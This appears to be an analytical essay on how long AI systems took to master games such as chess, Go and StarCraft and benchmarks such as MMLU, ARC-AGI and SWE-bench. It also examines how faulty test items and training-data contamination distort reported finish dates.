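In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero passed Stockfish at chess after 4 hours of training, Elmo at shogi after less than 2, and the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol after 8. The full runs took longer, although people often quote the 4 hours as the time AlphaZero needed to master chess. VentureBeat reports that the 2018 version trained for 9 hours on chess, about 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go.

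AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network. A single chip would have needed over two years to generate the games that the 5,000 chips produced in four hours of chess training, and about 178 years to generate those from the 13 days of Go training.

The eight-hour figure for Go also depends on a weak opponent. AlphaZero had to beat a program from early 2016. Silver and colleagues note that the strongest versions of AlphaGo trained for about 100 times as long, and they did not repeat that training.

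Earlier research accounts for most of what the four hours leave out. TD-Gammon combined a neural network with self-play in 1992, 25 years before AlphaZero, but the combination did not quickly work as well in other games. In 2015 Matthew Lai, then at Imperial College London, wrote Giraffe, a chess program that also learned for itself how to evaluate positions. Its rating was 2412, about the level of a good conventional program from the late 1990s. Lai then joined DeepMind and co-wrote the AlphaZero paper. The team already had AlphaGo Zero's procedure, developed over years of work on Go.

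Chess programs had also been rated above every human for more than a decade when AlphaZero arrived, so its four hours of training did not shorten the 49 years that chess took. The four hours show how quickly the method could be applied to another game whose rules a computer can simulate perfectly.

### Learning without the rules

AlphaZero needed the rules of a game to look ahead, and for many tasks nobody can write such rules down. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed that requirement with MuZero, which has three learned parts. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers. The second takes those numbers and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next list of numbers. The third predicts good moves and the likely outcome, as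 AlphaZero's network does. MuZero then searches through its own predictions instead of real positions. The numbers are trained only to be useful for predicting rewards, moves and outcomes, so they don't have to describe the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. With the same method, it set a new record on a benchmark of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. Researchers score these games as

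(program's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score),

where the human is a professional games tester. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041%. That sounds enormous, but many Atari games have no maximum score, and a program that never tires can collect points almost indefinitely. The median also hides the games where a program fails. Another DeepMind system, Agent57, was the first to beat the tester in all 57, in 2020, about seven years after the benchmark appeared.

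Each MuZero network trained for 12 hours, but on 20 billion frames of one game. A person would need over ten years of non-stop play to see that many at the console's 60 frames a second. A version designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and still had a median score of 731%. MuZero did not cover everything in the table. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that it does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

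### StarCraft as a test of the clock

StarCraft is a war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies without taking turns. AI Impacts counts 21 years from the game's release in 1998 to AlphaStar's win over the professional Grzegorz Komincz in December 2018.

StarCraft came with a computer opponent in 1998, but it is a bad reference point because, as Korzekwa notes, it could see what the other player was doing, which the game normally hides. The count also starts with the original StarCraft but ends with AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II. Counting from StarCraft II's release in 2010 gives about eight years.

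Serious research began well after 1998. According to Vinyals and colleagues, StarCraft programs had competed against each other for about a decade before their own work, but none had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player, although the best of them saw the whole map at once or made tens of thousands of actions a minute. DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, announced their project in November 2016 and released the software that connects programs to the game in August 2017. The win over Komincz came 25 months after the announcement. The time taken was therefore 21 years for the domain, eight years for the particular game or two years for the well-funded effort.

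The finish date is no more certain, because people disputed how AlphaStar controlled the game. Korzekwa compared its speed with Komincz's in one of their matches. AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to Komincz's 270, and its peak over five seconds was 495 to his 615. But Komincz reached his peak early on, by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where every action counted. In 20 professional-level games, Korzekwa found no human who clearly exceeded about 450 useful actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar averaged over 500 for more than five seconds on six occasions, and he concluded that its speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

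AlphaStar had also seen the whole visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it. In January 2019 Komincz played a version that had to use a camera, and he won by exploiting its poor handling of a simple harassing attack. That version had trained for only half as long, so its loss doesn't prove that the camera mattered.

DeepMind then limited a new version of AlphaStar to a camera view and at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that each of these can count as up to three on the game's own counter, so in theory the cap still allowed 792 actions a minute. In practice the peaks seem to have been lower. In recordings of games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar, Korzekwa found peaks of around 380, which came outside combat. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who advised on the limits, said that AlphaStar's control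 did not feel superhuman.

Under these conditions AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's European server and finished above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts it in the top 0.15%, which would leave about 135 people ahead of it. The final version played only 30 games with each of the three races, on four maps. Vinyals and colleagues say these anonymous games do not measure how well it would perform against people who could study it. Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. AlphaStar was a very strong player by October 2019, but nobody had shown that it could beat the best humans on equal terms.

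Canaan (2019) doubts that equal terms are possible in any game, because programs differ so much from people, and from each other, in how they see and act. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out every date in the table. It is serious for video games but matters little for chess or Go, where moving a piece faster gives a player no advantage.

StarCraft also shows the limits of self-play. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and that alone put it above 84% of players. In a scaled-down experiment, a version with no human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent, while a version with all the human data reached 1,540. A program that tries random actions will almost never find a strategy that takes thousands of correct steps to work.

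In simple self-play, a program could also learn to beat its latest version but forget how to beat an older one, going in circles as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind addressed this with a league of programs, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The league's 12 main members each trained for 44 days on 32 chips, or about 46 chip-years in total. The method was more general than a hand-written StarCraft program, but still required a large project for one game.

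### Language models at the board

General language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess, though they weren't built to play it, and anyone can give them a position as text. They play much worse than specialised programs.

The best independent evidence is *ChessArena* (2026), a peer-reviewed study that ran over 800 games with 13 language models. None of them beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateurs with an online rating of about 1100, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. Chess programs of the 1950s and 1960s have estimated ratings of 800 to 1,200, so these models would have been about level with them, though the rating scales differ. The models in the study are older than those on sale in October 2026. In the same study, a model with only 8 billion parameters came close to much larger ones after extra training on chess, so a lack of chess training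 probably explains part of the weakness.

Game Arena, run by Google's subsidiary Kaggle, provides a newer but less independent record of language models playing each other. According to Chessdom, a chess news site, the models in the first chess event worked from text alone, without tools or software to check whether a move was legal. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament in August 2025, so the host's own models did not always come first. In early 2026 Google added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players talk to each other to work out who is lying. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking. Google produced that result on its own platform, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated it. The rankings also compare the models only with one another, so a model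 could lead the poker ranking and still lose heavily to Libratus.

Pokémon became an informal test in February 2025, when Anthropic began to broadcast its Claude model playing *Pokémon Red*, a children's adventure game from the 1990s. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the sister game, *Pokémon Blue*. A developer outside Google ran it with a harness that gave the model a lot of help: it read the game's memory, described the map in text and let the model call on separate helpers to plan routes and solve puzzles. The first full run took about 813 hours, and a second, with an improved harness, took about half as long. A person usually needs around 30 hours. Part of that difference is the time the model needs to produce text before each button press, so the hours are a poor measure of how well it plays.

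Comparisons between models using the same harness are more useful. In 2025, a second independent developer ran two OpenAI models on *Pokémon Red*, and o3 needed about 18,000 steps to finish, while its successor, GPT-5, needed about 6,500. The models were evidently improving fast at the game, at least with that much help from the harness.

Without that help, models from the same period made little progress. VideoGameBench, an academic test from May 2025, gave models only the screen image and a description of the controls for a set of 1990s games. The best of them, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 0.5% of the test. The same model had finished Pokémon with a map and route planner but barely got past the opening stages of other games without them, which shows how much of its Pokémon success came from the harness. The VideoGameBench result is well over a year old, and newer models may do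 far better.

Specialised programs were still far ahead of language models at chess in all of these comparisons, and no language model has a published result close to theirs at Go or poker. The best human players may still be better than AI at StarCraft, since DeepMind seems never to have arranged a match between AlphaStar and a reigning champion under the 2019 limits.

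## How long tests of perception, language and reasoning took

A test usually counts as mastered when a system's score passes some figure for human performance, since there is no champion to beat. Tests use different units. The score on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is the share of digits a system reads correctly, while the score on Switchboard, a set of phone calls, is the share of words it gets wrong. Comparing tests therefore requires converting their scores to a common scale.

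### One chart for every test

The chart by Kiela and colleagues puts each test's first score at −1 and human performance at 0. Contextual AI gave the formula with its 2023 update:

(result − human) / |first baseline − human|

The first baseline is the best score in the paper that introduced the test. Suppose that score was 70, people got 90 and a new model gets 85. The model's point on the chart is (85 − 90) / |70 − 90| = −5/20 = −0.25, so the model has closed three quarters of the gap between the baseline and people. Error rates must first be converted to accuracies, or the curves would run downwards.

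The 2023 data cover twelve tests. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) uses the same data, with −100 in place of −1, and names each curve after a skill. It labels MNIST "handwriting recognition", although MNIST contains only single digits, which are much easier to recognize than the text of a full handwritten letter.

The date a curve crosses zero depends only on the human score, but the baseline changes how steep the curve looks. If the makers of the test in the example had tried only a weak system that scored 50, the same score of 85 would be plotted at −0.125, and the test would seem nearly mastered.

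A poor human figure does more harm because it changes when the curve crosses human level. On MMLU, the best system in the original paper scored 48.9%. If the human figure is the estimated expert score of 89.8%, the curve starts at −1, as it should. If it is the crowd workers' 34.5%, the formula gives (48.9 − 34.5) / |48.9 − 34.5| = +1, so the curve would start one unit above human level. The papers that introduced GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs) contain no human score, so someone had to supply one for the chart.

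How far a curve rises above zero means little, because the highest possible point depends on how well people scored. In the example, a perfect score would be at +0.5, but it would be at only about +0.07 if people had scored 98 instead of 90. A curve may flatten just above zero because the systems have almost no questions left to get right.

### The dates

The table lists the tests in order of release. Scores are percentages of correct answers unless the cell gives another measure. GLUE and SuperGLUE scores are averages over several tasks, and SQuAD 2.0 scores include partial credit. For tests without a usable human score, the table uses a round number as the endpoint, which marks progress but not human-level performance.

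| Test | Task | Released | First score | Finish line | Reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | transcribing phone calls | 1992 | over 40% of words wrong (1995) | 5.9% wrong, professional transcribers | October 2016 | 24 years |
| MNIST | reading handwritten digits | 1998 | 99.3% | 99.8%, rough human estimate | 2018 | 20 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | finding answers in a paragraph | June 2016 | 40.4% | 82.3%, crowd workers | January 2018 | 19 months |
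| GLUE | nine language tasks | April 2018 | about 70 | 87.1, crowd workers | June 2019 | 14 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | as SQuAD 1.1, with unanswerable questions | June 2018 | 66.3 | 89.5, crowd workers | March 2019 | 9 months |
| SuperGLUE | eight harder language tasks | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8, crowd workers | January 2021 | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | puzzles on coloured grids | November 2019 | 20% (2020) | 85%, the organisers' target | December 2024 | 61 months |
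| MMLU | exam questions | September 2020 | 48.9% | 89.8%, estimate for experts | December 2023 | 39 months |
| MATH | competition mathematics | March 2021 | 6.9% | 90%, one gold medallist | September 2024 | 42 months |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | July 2021 | 28.8% | 90%, round number | May 2024 | 34 months |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | October 2021 | about 55% | 90%, round number | March 2023 | 17 months |
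| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | November 2023 | 42% | 69.7%, people with doctorates | December 2024 | 13 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | August 2024 | 33.2% | 80%, round number | November 2025 | 15 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | January 2025 | 13.4% (text questions only) | 90%, round number | open: 61.4% in September 2026 | 20 months so far |
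| ARC-AGI-2 | harder grid puzzles | March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 60%, average person | February 2026 | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research mathematics | July 2025 | about 5% | 90%, round number | by September 2026 | at most 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | games without instructions | March 2026 | 0.50% | 100%, second-best of ten players | open: 62.7% in September 2026 on the standard harness | over 5 months so far |

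ImageNet would fit between MNIST and SQuAD, at five years from the first contest to the usual human figure.

### Speech and digits

The Switchboard speech recognition test uses phone conversations between strangers on set topics, which Texas Instruments recorded in the early 1990s. In 1995 a good IBM system got more than 40% of words wrong. In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had an error rate of 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers on the same calls. In March 2017 IBM reported that a more careful team of transcribers had an error rate of 5.1%, which neither company's system could match. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% in August 2017.

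That dispute shifted the date when systems reached human level by ten months. Ten months is a small part of 24 years, but it is longer than systems took to match the human score on SQuAD 2.0. The choice of human score therefore matters more for tests that systems mastered quickly.

AI systems took 20 years to beat the human error rate on MNIST, even though the best system in the original 1998 paper was already right 99.3% of the time. The human error rate of 0.2% is a rough estimate from the 1990s. A Swiss team reached 0.23% in 2012, and another group reported 0.18% in 2018. The test has 10,000 images, so the 2018 system made 18 mistakes, only two fewer than the human estimate. It would be fairer to say that machines were about as good as people by 2012, and that nobody can tell from this test when they became better.

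### Language tests from 2016 to 2021

SQuAD, a Stanford benchmark, pairs questions with Wikipedia paragraphs, and a system has to pick out the words that answer each question. The human score comes from comparing one crowd worker's answers with those of others. Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score for exact matches in January 2018. On the other official measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, systems did not pass the human score until that autumn. In June 2018 Stanford released SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the paragraph does not answer and that a system should decline. Nine months later, a system had passed the human score on that version too.

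GLUE, which combines nine tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, followed much the same course. Kiela and colleagues recall that its makers thought solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", which train a system on one task and reuse it on others. In October 2018 Google published BERT, a network pretrained on a large body of text and then adjusted to each task. Its successors passed the human average on GLUE in June 2019.

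By the dates in the table, AI systems took 14 months to pass the human level on GLUE and 20 months on its replacement, SuperGLUE. SuperGLUE was released in May 2019, and systems from Microsoft and Google passed its human average of 89.8 in January 2021. Contextual AI wrote that GLUE was saturated within a year and that the same happened "even faster" to SuperGLUE. This fits if "saturated" means close to the human average, since Google's T5 had reached 88.9 by October 2019, five months after SuperGLUE's release.

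GLUE also had no human baseline until 2019. The average human score published that year was 87.1, and the best systems were already close to it.

Kiela and colleagues were unimpressed by these victories. They wanted people to write new questions against the best current model and keep the ones it got wrong. An earlier test, Adversarial NLI, was built this way. Models that scored over 90% on older tests of the same kind scored no higher than 50% on its second and third rounds, where guessing among three options gives about 33%. Other test makers later adopted the method, which guarantees a low first score.

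### Exams, mathematics and code

The earlier figure for MMLU, between four and five years, was based only on OpenAI's models. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, which shortens the time to 39 months. For that score, Google sampled 32 answers to each question and used the majority answer when enough of them agreed. If only simpler procedures count, the time is still between four and five years.

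MATH is a set of competition problems for secondary-school students, from the same research group as MMLU. The group gave 20 problems each to a few university students. A doctoral student in computer science who did not much like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Google's Minerva passed the doctoral student's score in June 2022, 15 months after the benchmark's release, with 50.3%. OpenAI reported 94.8% for its reasoning model o1 on a sample of 500 problems in September 2024, 42 months after the release. Each human score comes from one person answering 20 problems, so both are only rough reference points.

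GSM8K has about 8,500 school-level math word problems, and its creators thought a bright pupil should be able to solve them all. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023. HumanEval has 164 tasks, each of which is to write a short Python function that passes a set of tests. GPT-4o scored 90.2% on it in May 2024. GSM8K, which sounds easier, took half as long as HumanEval to go from release to a score of 90%, but the first score on it was also much higher.

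Epoch AI has itself tested many models on GPQA Diamond, so its scores don't depend on what each company chose to report. GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in the same month as the test, scored 42%. Claude 3 Opus scored 47% in early 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54% that June. The December 2024 release of o1 scored 76% or 77%, depending on the run, while a version of OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o from the previous month scored 48%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 84% in March 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 87% that July.

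OpenAI had people with doctorates answer the same questions, and they scored 69.7%. The original paper gives about 81% for its own experts, but the Diamond set was built from questions that experts tended to answer correctly, which biases this figure upward. The choice between the two figures makes little difference, since AI systems passed the lower one after 13 months and the higher one after 16.

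SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, when the best score was 33.2%. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to score above 80% in a single attempt. Programmers who checked the tasks estimated how long each repair would take, but nobody measured how many a programmer would get right, so the human score is unknown. The highest achievable score is also unknown because some of the tasks are faulty.

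### ARC-AGI, version one

The same people made three ARC-AGI tests, each intended to be easy for humans and hard for machines. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", turns the first grid into the second. The system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The puzzles need hardly any knowledge, and each has its own rule, so a system can't prepare for them by reading.

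The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for AI systems for more than four years. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version, the winner of a 2020 contest solved 20% of the private puzzles with program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. From 2020 to early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best ARC-AGI score stayed around 34%.

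Then Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, put up a large prize. ARC Prize, the organisation they founded to run the contest, announced it on 11 June 2024 and reported a record of 39% ten days later. A team had passed 40% by 19 July, and the year's best entry scored 55.5%. The target was 85%, so Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) still described the test as unbeaten in *ARC Prize 2024* on 5 December, and called it the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world.

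It stayed unsolved for 15 more days. On 20 December ARC Prize published results for o3, OpenAI's second reasoning model, which scored 75.7% within the organisers' cost limit and 87.5% with roughly 170 times as much computing. The higher score was above 85%, though it would not have won the prize, because contest entries had to run on modest hardware without an internet connection and were tested on a different set of hidden puzzles. By July 2026 the leading models scored about 97%.

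A system passed the target on the first version 61 months after its release and six months after a large cash prize was offered. The prize does not fully explain this, because the system was not an entry but a general reasoning model that OpenAI would probably have built anyway.

### Version two

ARC Prize (2025) released the second version of its ARC-AGI benchmark on 24 March 2025. The grids look the same as in the first version, but the puzzles often combine several rules or use a rule whose effect depends on context. Language models without extra reasoning scored 0%, and commercial reasoning models scored in the single digits. The Decoder reported that the program that won the 2024 prize scored 53.5% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new ones.

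ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. According to eWeek, the average person solved 60% of the puzzles at a cost of $17 per puzzle, while OpenAI's o1-pro solved 1% at $200 per puzzle. The human level could be set at 60%, the average individual's score, or at 100%, the score a panel pooling its answers is guaranteed by the way the puzzles were selected.

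*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) described the new test in May 2025, when o3 scored 3.0%. By February 2026, 11 months after the test's release, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, well above the average person. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. None of these models has matched the pooled panel.

Progress was slower in the contest, where entries again had to run on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives 24% as the best score among that year's entries, only about three months before Deep Think's 84.6%. Much of the difference must come from the computing power and training behind a big company's model, so a claim that "AI took 11 months" to master the second version applies to a handful of companies with very large budgets.

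### Version three

The third version, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with simple turn-based games. The system gets no instructions and has to work out what its moves do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation had solved all 135 games.

The scoring is different too. For each level ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needed:

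level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

Each model is compared with the second-best of ten first-time players, a stricter standard than the average used for version two. A model that takes 100 actions where that player took 10 gets 1% for the level, rather than 10%. Later levels count for more. The score counts only actions that change the game, so thinking time doesn't affect it.

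At the launch the best score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and a revision in April raised the best launch-era score to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The squaring makes these scores lower than a plain success rate would be, but averages below 1% still mean that the models finished hardly any levels. ARC Prize planned to stop models at about five times the human number of actions, and a model that finished a level at that limit would still get (1/5)² = 4% for it.

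OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later raised the record to 7.8%. On 24 July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and so could have trained it on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. On a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Ning expects interactive reasoning to develop as coding did, where developers first trained for the best-known tests and broader ability came later.

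On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that similar settings tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. By the second harness's result, AI mastered ARC-AGI-3 in a little over five months, but by the standard harness's result, it still hadn't by September 2026.

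A score of 62.7% can reflect different kinds of performance because the formula combines how many levels a model completes with how few actions it uses. A model that completed every level with 26% more actions than the reference player would get about 63%, and so would one that played 63% of the weighted levels perfectly and failed the rest. ARC Prize adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. The reference player is the second-best of ten, a higher standard than the median, so this figure alone doesn't show that Astra met the scoring standard.

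The start date is also debatable, because ARC Prize showed an early version in the summer of 2025, about eight months before the full release, and developers could have begun working on the format then.

On all three versions of ARC-AGI, machines started near the bottom and people near the top. The times to reach the target were 61 months for the first version, 11 for the second and 5 or more for the third. These times don't cleanly measure a speed-up, because the target was 85% for the first version, the average person's score for the second and an unusually good player's for the third. The third version also tests something the others don't. Interest in the test changed too. Few large companies cared about the first version for most of its 61 months, but by 2026 they all wanted to lead on a new version.

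### Tests no ordinary person could pass

Other test makers instead collected questions that are hard for nearly everyone. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by about a thousand specialists. Contributors had to try each question on leading models first, and the organisers considered only those the models failed, which ensured that first scores would be low.

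Lee gives o3-mini's 13.4% as the best score at the exam's release, though that model came out about a week later and its score covers only the questions without images. By April 2026 Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7%, and Lee thought models might begin to saturate the exam in another year or two. By September the best score had reached 61.4%. The scores don't all cover the same questions, so comparing the first with the last misstates the gain by a few points, but that difference can't explain a rise this large.

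This exam has no single human level, so nobody can say when a model will reach it. An ordinary educated adult would get almost nothing right. A professor of ancient languages might answer a few questions in her field but do no better than an ordinary adult on organic chemistry. A team with one specialist for every question would score close to 100%, since each question came from someone who believed they knew the answer. A model that scores 61.4% covers a wider range of subjects than any individual, but may still be worse than the relevant specialist on any given question.

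FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, could take a research mathematician weeks. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, or two or three. Epoch AI found errors and published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026. In September, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on that set, missing about one problem, and that it later solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved.

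The two scores come from different sets of problems, but even if the early model had failed all seven that Epoch AI dropped, its score on the remaining 43 would have been only about 6% instead of 5%. Corrected answers might have added a little more. Almost all of the rise must be real improvement on these problems or very similar ones.

In 2025 Epoch AI tried to measure human performance on FrontierMath by giving 23 of the easier problems to eight teams of mathematicians and subject experts, who had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. These scores reflect the time limit as much as the teams' ability. A fair trial on Tier 4 would need weeks of work from specialists in each branch of mathematics, and a different person would probably still solve each problem. The table therefore sets the finish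 line at 90% rather than at a human score, and passing it doesn't mean that Astra is better than mathematicians at mathematics.

### What the dates support

The tests that have a human figure or an official target fall into four groups by release date. AI systems took 20 years or more to reach that figure or target on the two tests from the 1990s, and between 9 and 19 months on those from 2016 to 2018. The next four tests, released from May 2019 to March 2021, took 20, 39, 42 and 61 months. The two newest, GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, took 13 and 11 months.

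The times fell sharply between the 1990s and the late 2010s, but they haven't shrunk steadily since, and the quickest test in the table, SQuAD 2.0, dates from 2018. The times appear to fall smoothly from decades to months if the middle group is left out, but show no change if the comparison starts in 2018.

The times are also not fully independent, because one advance can bring systems to the finish line on several tests. Systems built on BERT's method reached it on SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE within a few months of each other. OpenAI's new reasoning models reached it on MATH, ARC-AGI-1 and GPQA Diamond between September and December 2024. Those three tests took 42, 61 and 13 months, and nearly all of the difference comes from their publication dates.

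AI systems started much further behind people on the newer tests. On GLUE, the first system scored about 70 points against 87 for people, whereas on ARC-AGI-2 the models started at 3% against 60%. Closing the ARC-AGI-2 gap in 11 months is arguably more impressive than closing the GLUE gap in 14, but points on the two tests are not equivalent, and whether shorter times mean faster progress depends on how hard each test is.

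In September 2026, Humanity's Last Exam was still open after 20 months, longer than GLUE or GPQA Diamond took from start to finish, and its best score was nearly 30 points short of 90%. ARC-AGI-3 was open only on the standard harness. Newer models may have changed both results since then. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

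## Checking that a high score means the skill is there

A system can reach a benchmark's finish line without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, or have the skill and still fall short. Either way, the finish date is wrong. Faulty questions or the harness can cause both errors. Training aimed at one kind of puzzle, or test answers in the training data (contamination), can make the date too early. Even a genuine score may be weak evidence that the system can do useful work.

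### Faulty items

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to fix an earlier benchmark. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500. Each task gives the model a description of a bug and the project's code from before the fix. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result.

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the test was limiting scores, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem. They found that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any person or model to solve.

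The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accept only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests load a function called get_annotation, which isn't named in the description, so a model that fixes the bug but picks another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. For example, the description of one task covers a single bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, but the tests check for three because the original programmer fixed three at once.

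The 59.4% covers only problems that were hard for o3, so it doesn't apply to the whole test. Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, so a model without luck or inside knowledge could score at most about 83.6%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had put the error rate at 5–10%. The slowdown near 80% was probably due more to the test than to the models, and anyone waiting for 90% would have wrongly concluded that AI had stopped improving.

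Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate grew even more, so a low published error rate may only reflect a lack of thorough checking. When the test was new, Epoch AI had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4 alone, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

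These faults had made scores understate the models' ability. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings much the same. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had used many repeated runs to estimate how much of the test the models of the day could ever solve. At the time, Epoch AI thought that only 7% of the problems were faulty, so errors in the test probably account for some of the apparent limit on the models.

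The obvious check is to have experts look at the items that the best models keep failing, but this can't find tests that are too easy to pass.

### Faults that raise the score

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After agents investigated them, a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the test). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

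The record score is 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but no model could score much above 70% if every broken task were impossible. The lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105.

Some of these passes are explained by weak tests, which let an incomplete repair through. The agents identified this fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers identified it as the main fault in about 69. At least 26 to 36 passes, roughly, were therefore on tasks judged to be broken in some other way. In those cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the answer before, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

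A faulty item can therefore delay a finish date by failing a system that solves the problem as described, or bring it forward by passing a system that has already learned what the hidden tests require.

### Answers seen in training

OpenAI had direct evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task's tests require a setting called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, and that hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

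Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. The record in February 2026 was 80.9%, and losing five tasks would have put it below 80%. OpenAI published no such count for Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to pass 80%, so the finish date of November 2025 could be wrong even though the score is correct.

To see how widespread the exposure was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some of the repairs or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from the identification number alone, and Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

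A model's ability to recite a repair proves that it has seen the repair, but seeing it may not have raised the model's score, so the 31 tasks are better evidence. OpenAI also had a motive to discredit the test, since a rival had reached 80% on it first, although the findings are at least as embarrassing for OpenAI's own model.

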